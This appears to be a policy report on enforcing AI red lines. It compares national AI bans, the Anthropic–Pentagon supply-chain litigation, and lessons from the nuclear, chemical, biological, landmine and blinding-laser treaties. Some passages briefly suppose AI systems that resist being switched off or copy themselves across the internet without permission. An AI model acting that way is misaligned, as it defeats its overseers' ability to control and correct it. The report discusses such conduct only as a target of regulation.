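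The six areas of concern from the Global Call's workshops cover 43 percent of the prohibitions. Eight of the EU's provisions on surveillance and biometric data fall outside those areas, although the campaign names mass surveillance among its examples.

Legislators have mostly acted where they already had a suitable law to extend. Many countries had criminal laws on abuse images and regulators for online safety, and could extend both to cover AI. They have no comparable laws or regulators for AI systems that resist being switched off. This helps explain why national prohibitions mostly address uses, whereas the international debate focuses on capabilities. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities.

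Absolute bans are the least likely to include a way of detecting violations. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 name no detection method, often because they come from criminal codes and ethics charters that rely on complaints or ordinary police work. Conditional bans more often belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors.

### What a treaty would require at home

If several of these governments ratified a treaty containing the earlier sample clause on biological weapons, they would need a legal definition of the models it covers, a requirement that developers submit those models to a trial, a laboratory to run the trial, and an authority that can refuse a release. They could not meet these needs by adjusting a ban on surveillance or fake images.

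Most jurisdictions have little of this. Only five binding instruments in the study define general-purpose AI or a similar category, and at most two jurisdictions, the EU and South Korea, legally require developers to evaluate their models. Only two documents include tests of how much a model helps its users: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a description of the UK AI Security Institute's methods. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The UK institute, for example, could run the trial in the sample clause but could not stop the release of a model that failed.

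Countries might also claim that their existing rules satisfy a treaty. Schwab and colleagues found four very different approaches to loss of control. Emirati ethics guidelines forbid AI from autonomously hurting or deceiving people. The Australian state of New South Wales limits self-replication and asks for real-time kill switches, India wants people to approve critical actions, and the EU's code commits developers not to proceed in certain cases. A system that copied itself without permission would conflict with the New South Wales rule, but not necessarily with the Indian one. If a treaty only required "appropriate measures" against loss of control, all four governments could say they had complied.

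Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many of these gaps before they agree on which capabilities to prohibit, for instance by giving their evaluators legal powers and deciding who monitors each ban. The nudification ban suggests that this can happen quickly, since the EU went from the Grok scandal to a rule covering general-purpose systems in less than a year. But legislators were reacting to thousands of fake images, and they can't wait for a comparable scandal before regulating AI help with biological weapons.

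### The national security exemption

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company barred by the Act from selling a face-recognition tool to the police can therefore sell the same tool to an intelligence agency for national security work. Schwab and colleagues found similar exemptions in many of the jurisdictions they studied.

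Governments have reasons to exempt military and national security uses of AI besides a wish to escape their own rules. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and publishing a description of a military system could help an enemy defeat it. But secrecy alone doesn't justify exempting these uses from a prohibition, because a parliament could outlaw a practice everywhere and let judges or inspectors with security clearance check the secret uses.

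The exemption removes some of the most widely supported red lines from the law. Autonomous weapons and AI control of nuclear launch are military matters, and intelligence agencies have the ability and the incentive to conduct mass surveillance. A country could copy every prohibition in Article 5, along with the exemption, and still leave its armed forces and intelligence agencies free to do all three.

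### Anthropic's two limits

Where no law limits a government's use of AI, a supplier may try to limit it by contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic tried this with the US Department of War. The department's terms of use for Claude allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance while those limits were in force.

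In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

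The department replied that no company should have a veto over military decisions. Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Such a call could delay a commander during an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) adds that the armed forces can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Another argument for the department's position is that voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's terms of service.

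Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke a law to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security. These threats seem inconsistent, since one treats the product as a danger and the other as a necessity. At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

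### Two courts, two answers

The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains how the laws differ.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
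| Who can pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Relevant conduct | Sabotage or subversion | Also to "otherwise manipulate" a product, whatever the motive |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The different wording of the laws explains part of the conflict, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motives. In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the department kept negotiating after calling Anthropic an unacceptable risk. Michael wrote to the company on 4 March that "we are very close here". Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. The majority in Washington found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing its terms, regardless of what the company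 had said about AI policy.

They also disagreed about whether Anthropic could enforce its limits. Lin found that the company can't see how the department uses Claude, and can't change or shut down a model once it is in place. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that Anthropic could build its limits into Claude through training, so a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a developer with no control over a delivered model can still decide during training what the next one will refuse. However, the department tests each new model before approving it, which should reveal at least some of those refusals.

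Judge Karen Henderson argued in her September dissent that Congress had been worried about threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. The majority's reading could discourage developers from adopting the kind of behaviour red line that many governments want. A company that trained its model never to select human targets could lose its defence business under the same law, even if it explained the restriction in advance.

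The appeals ruling may not be final. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because the court has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

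Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not prohibit autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, because the government could use another company's model. Nobody in the California case disputed that the department may choose another supplier, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If Congress outlawed those two practices, the department's standard "all lawful uses" clause would exclude them, whichever company supplied the model.

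## What do the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties show?

National AI laws mostly exempt armed forces and intelligence agencies, but governments have accepted international limits on their most destructive weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 restricts which states may have nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 ban those weapons for every member. Almost every state has joined all three, but the treaties differ widely in how well they meet the five conditions for an enforceable prohibition.

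| Condition | Nuclear (NPT) | Chemical (CWC) | Biological (BWC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Partly: a clear ban for most states, but "nuclear weapon" is undefined | Yes: toxic chemicals meant for weapons, plus lists of the main ones | Partly: agents without a peaceful justification, but no lists or amounts |
| Measurement | Yes: kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Yes: declared tonnes and laboratory analysis | No |
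| Outside verification | Yes, but weaker where states refuse extra inspections | Yes: routine inspections, and challenge inspections that nobody has used | No: states report on themselves |
| Consequence | Partly: referral to the UN Security Council | Partly: loss of voting rights, or referral to the Council | Partly: a complaint to the Council |
| Responsible bodies | Yes: the IAEA and its board | Yes: the OPCW | Partly: meetings of members and a very small support office |

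None of the three treaties fully meets the condition on consequences, because the strongest penalties depend on the Security Council. The five countries with a veto there (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) are also the only ones the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that a new international authority own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, including uranium mines and enrichment plants. Any national project of that kind would be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to guess what a government intended to do with it. No state would be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

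The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted to outlaw and destroy them first. The American plan required the Soviets to open their mines and factories while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb. The United States, however, would have had to disarm under the Soviet plan before it could check anything. A UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

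Ozga (2001) writes in *The Principles of Nuclear Control* that states in these talks set aside desirable controls to protect their economic and political sovereignty. The Baruch Plan met the five conditions better on paper than any of the three treaties in the table, but it never took effect.

An AI agreement between a leading country and one that is catching up could also fail over who gives something up first. Small simultaneous steps might help, such as both countries registering their chips on the same day and each admitting inspectors to one data centre.

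### The bargain that replaced it

The NPT required much less than the Baruch Plan would have. The five states that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return gained access to peaceful nuclear technology.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped keep the number low, along with American promises to defend allies and the high cost of building a bomb.

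The nuclear powers have not satisfied the other NPT members that they are keeping their commitment to pursue disarmament. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the nine nuclear-armed countries had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and about 90 percent of them were American or Russian. The last treaty limiting those two arsenals expired in February 2026. In May, the NPT review conference ended without agreement on a final document for the third time in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure largely to a dispute over wording about Iran.

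A similar bargain for AI could let a few countries keep frontier models while the others gave up developing them in return for access. The NPT suggests that many governments would accept such a division, at least for a time, but would lose patience if the leading countries treated their privileges as permanent.

### How inspectors count plutonium

The NPT doesn't define a nuclear weapon, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the material needed to make one. It uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The agency also sets a detection time, which is the longest that may pass between a diversion of material and its discovery, according to the US regulator NRC. For bomb-ready material,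 that time is about a month.

These thresholds are partly a matter of judgement. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an advisory group proposed the first figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them as such. Inspectors have still used them as a common standard for almost fifty years. A threshold for AI could also start as a provisional figure, without waiting for scientists to agree on the perfect one.

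To check a nuclear plant, inspectors take the opening stock of material, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what is there. The difference is rarely zero because no measurement is exact. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, an error of 80 kg could hide enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved the material. Accounting for the computing time of AI chips has the same weakness, because in a country with many chips a small percentage error could hide a large amount of computing.

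### What Iraq hid

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and appeared to comply fully. The treaty, as quoted by the IAEA, requires safeguards on nuclear material in "all peaceful nuclear activities" within a member state, but in practice inspectors looked mainly at what governments declared.

The IAEA Bulletin (1992) reports that inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, twice a year, but the declared buildings occupied not much more than a quarter of the site. The agency had no hard information about what went on in the rest. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council uncovered an advanced weapons programme. Iraq denied any weapons work until the inspectors' seventh inspection in October 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

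The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so they can look for undeclared material as well as count what a government has declared. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes that the protocol is voluntary.

The IAEA reported that 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had brought the protocol into force by the end of 2024. The agency could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could conclude this only about the material that governments had declared.

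Inspectors checking a register of AI data centres would need similar powers from the start. If they could visit only registered sites, a government could follow the rules at those sites while training a prohibited model at an unregistered one.

### North Korea and the countries outside the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but allowed full inspections only in 1992. IAEA inspectors found signs of cheating almost at once. The plutonium that North Korea had declared did not match their samples and the nuclear waste, which suggested that it had undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused access to two sites that might have explained the mismatch.

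In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, which North Korea also refused. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that the board referred the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply. By then North Korea had announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision in June, one day before the 90-day notice period ended.

Inspectors stayed at the main nuclear site under a later deal with the United States until that deal collapsed. In December 2002 North Korea cut the agency's seals, disrupted its cameras and expelled its inspectors, according to Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, and claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had used up the other 89 in 1993.

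North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, fourteen years after inspectors found the mismatch. Other governments had plenty of time to act, but they disagreed about how much pressure to apply and feared a war. A prohibited AI training run would leave them far less time.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. The IAEA inspects only specific facilities and materials in those countries. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology then coordinated their export controls, which made it harder for countries outside the treaty to buy that technology. Chip exporters could put similar pressure on a country that refused to join an AI agreement, but such pressure has limits. India kept its weapons, and the exporters exempted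 it from their main restriction in 2008.

### What the attacks on Iran did to verification

Iran shows what can happen when governments use force against a suspected violator. In 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s. The agency calculated that by June of that year Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That material contained roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or about ten of what the IAEA calls "significant quantities", though a typical weapon would have required further enrichment. Iran denies that it wants a bomb.

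Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and a second war began in February 2026. In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the sites bombed in 2025, and nobody outside Iran could be sure what had happened to the uranium. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

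The IAEA's June resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), states that the agency can't verify that Iran has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The agency's board adopted it by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, and referred Iran to the Security Council in September. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran objects that two nuclear-armed states attacked facilities under international inspection.

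The air strikes damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and the attackers may have valued that more than inspections. But the strikes also left inspectors knowing less about the material that mattered most. The draft treaty on superintelligence carries a similar risk because it would allow attacks on data centres as a last resort. A government that expected an attack could copy a model's weights to another site, and would have a strong reason to keep inspectors away afterwards.

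### A chemical ban with a purpose and a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans toxic chemicals and their ingredients unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. It therefore allows chlorine for treating water but not for filling bombs. Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers poisons invented after the treaty was written.

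Inspectors can't read intentions, so the treaty adds three lists of chemicals. The first contains those, such as sarin, that have hardly any use except as weapons. A country may keep no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection. The second list includes thiodiglycol, which can be used to make ink or mustard gas. The third covers chemicals that industry uses on a large scale, such as phosgene, which is used to make some plastics. Governments must declare plants that handle more than set amounts of the listed chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects some of those plants.

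In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. The treaty already banned its use as a weapon, and in 2019 the members added two families of Novichok agents to the first list. Drafters of an AI agreement could use the same structure, a broad prohibition with a technical annex. But the 2019 change was the first time the members had added warfare agents to the lists since the treaty took effect in 1997.

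Any member of the CWC can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The OPCW's executive council can block it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The host may cover sensitive equipment that is unrelated to the accusation. No government has ever demanded such an inspection, perhaps because a mistaken accuser would be embarrassed and might face one in return. Challenge inspections might go unused under an AI treaty too, so the treaty would have to rely mainly on routine inspections.

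The CWC's greatest success is the destruction of every chemical weapon stockpile that its members declared. Eight countries destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Destroying a chemical agent eliminates it permanently, but a developer that deletes a prohibited AI model can't easily prove that nobody has kept a copy.

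### Syria after it joined

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and other countries helped remove and destroy them during a civil war. But Syria did not declare everything. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW found that its forces later used chlorine several times and sarin in 2017.

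Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto to end that joint investigation in late 2017. The following year, a majority of OPCW members voted to let the organisation itself identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

An AI agreement could copy this use of majority voting, so that one powerful country couldn't keep a violator's name out of an official report. But the resulting penalty may not be strong. President Bashar al-Assad's government lost its vote at the OPCW and stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The OPCW later estimated that more than 100 sites might be linked to the old chemical programme, far more than Assad had declared.

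### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. It forbids members to develop or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. It specifies no quantities, requires no measurements and creates no inspectorate. The BWC had 184 members in December 2022, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention* ("Agreement on an expert group to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention").

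The Soviet Union was one of the three official sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked for Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian research body. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed.

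Governments should not rely heavily on whistleblowers to expose a secret AI project, since so many Soviet scientists and officials kept a secret for over fifteen years. The Soviet case also shows that a government may sign a ban partly to gain an advantage over rivals that obey it.

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably not detect violations but could expose American biodefence work and trade secrets. The concern about detection had some force, because a vaccine factory can produce a dangerous microbe and clean its tanks before inspectors arrive. Coe and Vaynman describe this dual problem, in which inspections reveal too little about cheating while exposing too much other information.

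A working group set up in 2022 has revived the subject. The group decides by consensus. Most delegations support the direction of the draft, but Iran and Russia have raised objections, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States has also questioned references to "legally-binding" verification.

By late August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the text. All of it remains provisional until they accept the whole document. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini's warning that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026.

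Even a successful session would not establish laboratory inspections. The draft would prepare two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to promote cooperation. It would also list questions for further talks on verification. States would decide at a review conference in 2027 what to do with the proposals.

Biological weapons have nevertheless not become widespread. CBW Events attributes this in large part to the treaty. Governments may also have avoided biological weapons because such weapons act slowly and can infect the side that uses them. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a government that sees little use in a weapon is also more willing to ban it. The BWC is therefore weak evidence that a ban without verification would restrain countries that strongly want what it prohibits.

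### What carries over to AI?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* considers the nuclear and chemical regimes the strongest precedents for enforceable AI rules. The nuclear comparison works best for chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that chips and nuclear material both have civilian and military uses, are expensive, and come from concentrated supply chains, and inspectors can count both.

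The comparison is much weaker for a finished model. Eight kilograms of plutonium can be in only one place, and making another eight takes a reactor and months of work. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector checking the owner's stock would find nothing missing. The thief could make a thousand more copies in an afternoon. Rules modelled on nuclear safeguards would therefore have to focus on training and on securing the weights.

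A purpose-based definition like the CWC's is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Quantity often reveals a chemical's purpose, because a hospital might need a few grams of a toxic substance but has no use for fifty tonnes. Quantity is less revealing for AI, because one copy of a model can help ten thousand students and one poisoner on the same day. AI is closer to biology in this respect, since a small biological sample can grow into a large one and vaccines and weapons require much of the same equipment.

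The chemical treaty is a better guide to dealing with private companies. Its members must use criminal law to apply the ban to everyone on their territory, and commercial plants must admit international inspectors. Chemical companies helped negotiators design inspections that would protect trade secrets. But the ban required little sacrifice from these companies, since hardly any of them made money from nerve gas. A limit on frontier models, by contrast, could affect an AI company's most valuable product.

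Slow changes to inspection rules are a greater problem for AI than they were for nuclear safeguards. The IAEA's members took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol after the discoveries in Iraq, and a quarter of the states with comprehensive safeguards had not brought it into force in 2024. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given AI capability each year, the compute needed would fall to one sixty-fourth in six years. An AI agreement would need to let inspectors adopt new methods without another round of ratification.

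The three treaties also suggest that governments give up weapons more easily when they don't think they need them. Gas is much less useful against soldiers with masks and protective suits, and the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. None of the five official nuclear powers has given up the bomb. Armed forces want AI for intelligence, planning and weapons, so a general limit on capability would probably meet the same resistance as nuclear disarmament. They would lose much less from a ban on models that help novices make viruses.

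Many researchers therefore prefer to combine parts of several institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals that draw on the IAEA, the UN's climate science panel, the physics laboratory CERN and the body that sets standards for civil aviation. An AI agreement could account for chips as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material, and borrow the CWC's arrangements for companies and its updatable lists.

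### Could the existing treaties cover AI-assisted weapons?

Governments could also apply the existing weapons treaties to AI without waiting for a new treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that some researchers consider new AI treaties infeasible in the short to medium term and prefer coordination through existing initiatives and institutions. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has trained inspectors and a network of laboratories, which a new organisation might need a decade to assemble.

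The bans on biological and chemical weapons already cover weapons made with the help of AI. The Biological Weapons Convention applies to biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes a virus designed by an AI system. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to help anyone make chemical weapons "in any way". That ban would cover a new nerve agent designed by AI even if it appeared on none of the convention's lists of chemicals.

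Finding such weapons would be harder. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report by fifteen experts, warns that thousands of chemicals related to known warfare agents may be as lethal but fall outside current controls. It cites an experiment by Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022), who altered a commercial drug-discovery model to propose tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity. Similar tools might find ways to make known agents from unmonitored ingredients. Turning a prediction into a weapon would still be difficult, because the molecule may be impossible to make or may break down in storage.

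The OPCW experts are also concerned about "cloud laboratories", where customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiments. A customer may never have to buy a suspicious chemical or piece of equipment, so monitoring such purchases could miss some experiments. The report cites research by RAND that identified 15 organisations offering these services.

None of the OPCW report's sixteen recommendations would create a new prohibition. The report recommends that the organisation keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, warn those companies about misuse, and develop a list of warning signs for national authorities. One sign would be a customer who repeatedly asks, without a legitimate reason, how to make highly toxic chemicals. It also discusses identity checks for customers and tests of models before release, but these would be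 voluntary unless a government required them.

Half of the recommendations concern how the OPCW could use AI. It needs help processing the declarations that about 90 countries submit, some of which are more than 2,000 pages long. Nearly a third of these countries use non-standard formats, including handwriting, so staff have to type in the information. The experts also suggest using AI to search for dangerous chemicals missing from the lists. This could speed up updates to the lists, but the results would be risky to publish because they would amount to a catalogue of possible weapons.

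The report was mandated to help carry out the existing treaty, so the absence of new bans doesn't mean they were considered unnecessary. The law does leave a large gap. A company that deliberately helps a customer make sarin is breaking the ban, but one that releases a general-purpose chatbot has a peaceful purpose, even if the chatbot could help a novice through the same process. Neither treaty clearly requires the company to test for that ability or to withhold a model that has it.

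Amending the CWC to require such tests would be very difficult, since any member can block an amendment by voting against it. The BWC would be easier to use because it already obliges governments to "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons on their territory. At the 2027 review conference, members could agree that this includes testing frontier models and requiring safeguards. The sample clause on biological weapons could then become a model for national laws, without a new treaty. But the conference works by consensus, and the BWC has no inspectors to check whether the tests took place.

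Somebody would also have to develop the tests for chemical weapons. The blog post *Mind the Chemical Gap* by osint4cbrne argues that safety tests for frontier models measure biological risk in detail but mostly ignore chemical risk. The OPCW could help design better ones, since staff at its laboratories know which steps in making chemical weapons are hardest, but it would need developers' cooperation to run them.

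Extending the treaties would address only part of one of the six areas of concern from the Global Call's workshops. That area is AI help with weapons of mass destruction, which include radiological weapons, and no comparable treaty bans those. The NPT limits who may have nuclear weapons but doesn't require a human to decide on their use, so a nuclear power could hand its launch decisions to an AI system without violating the treaty. None of the three treaties would prohibit a company from building an AI system that copies itself across the internet, as long as the system had nothing to do with weapons.

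## Why were blinding lasers and landmines banned when autonomous weapons were not?

Governments have also tried to ban weapons that armies use in ordinary battles. Three of those attempts began under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. The treaty's rules are in five protocols, on subjects such as incendiary weapons, and states choose which to accept.

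The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. If each independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance of at least one objection would be 72 percent. The members reached consensus on banning blinding lasers in 1995 but not on banning landmines in 1996. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on any binding rule.

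### A weapon that few armies wanted

By the mid-1990s, laser weapons that could blind people from a long distance were close to entering service. The Chinese arms maker Norinco was advertising one at arms fairs, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser. Sweden and Switzerland had called for a ban in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then brought doctors and military specialists together to study what such weapons would do to people.

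The Pentagon resisted a ban until it changed its policy in September 1995. A month later it cancelled the rifle-mounted laser, and CCW members agreed on a protocol in Vienna. The protocol forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss of sight to below 20/200 with both eyes open, which an eye doctor can measure. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from a sign that most people can read from 200 feet.

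The ban on blinding lasers let armies keep almost every laser they valued. They can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable an enemy's cameras, and accidentally blinding someone with one of these is not a violation. Bullets could already do anything essential that the banned lasers could. The banned lasers might also have become cheap enough for terrorists to use against pilots.

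The blinding-laser protocol has no inspectors or penalties, and it doesn't forbid states to develop or manufacture the weapons. It has a clear definition and a way to measure the injury, but it meets none of the other three conditions for an enforceable prohibition. Still, no army is known to have deployed blinding lasers widely since it was adopted. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites the protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before it spreads, which is true, but governments had little need for the weapon they gave up.

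### A ban without the largest armies

Anti-personnel mines were already in the ground in dozens of countries, where they killed and maimed thousands of people a year. In May 1996, CCW members tightened an older protocol on mines, for example by requiring that metal detectors be able to find them, but could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them back to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a treaty banning the mines.

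At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, negotiators no longer needed everyone's consent and could settle disputes by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

The treaty covers mines that explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It still allows mines designed to be set off by vehicles and mines that a soldier detonates on seeing the enemy. The treaty therefore already distinguishes between weapons that a person fires and weapons that the victim sets off, which is close to the distinction campaigners now want for autonomous weapons.

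Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear their minefields within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear mines. They have destroyed more than 55 million mines. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and by 2023 only about a dozen still did or reserved the right to.

The treaty also influenced some countries that never joined. Legal trade in the mines almost disappeared because most potential customers had promised not to buy any. Members could not help the United States use mines in joint operations, which made the mines awkward for an army that usually fights alongside allies. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) notes that the United States gradually stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. But this restraint depended on each president, and in November 2024 Joe Biden approved a transfer of anti-personnel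 mines to Ukraine. Russia, also outside the treaty, has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia. Their governments argued that Russia had never accepted the ban and that they needed every available means of slowing an invasion. Finland had already destroyed about a million mines to comply with the treaty.

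Leaving was easy because the treaty requires only six months' notice and imposes no penalty. But a country at war when the notice period ends must remain a member until the war is over. This rule was meant to protect the ban when armies would be most tempted to break it, but it may also have encouraged Russia's neighbours to leave before a war could prevent them from doing so. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave. In 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the text does not provide for suspension and several members objected.

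About 160 countries remain, including Norway, which also borders Russia, so the withdrawals don't show that the ban has collapsed. But some governments evidently accepted it assuming they wouldn't have to fight a large neighbour that had kept its mines. An AI red line that only some military powers accept could lose members in the same way, starting with those that feel most threatened.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

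An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In an interview with the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces the diplomatic talks on these weapons to a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that CCW members agreed the same year to discuss them. The members held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of government experts.

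In 2019 the experts agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons. A review conference in 2021 could have started treaty negotiations, but it scheduled only ten more days of meetings for 2022, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*.

Supporters of a treaty then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The first resolution there, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Governments' replies to its request for views include some of the clearest statements of the case against a treaty.

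### What does a person have to control?

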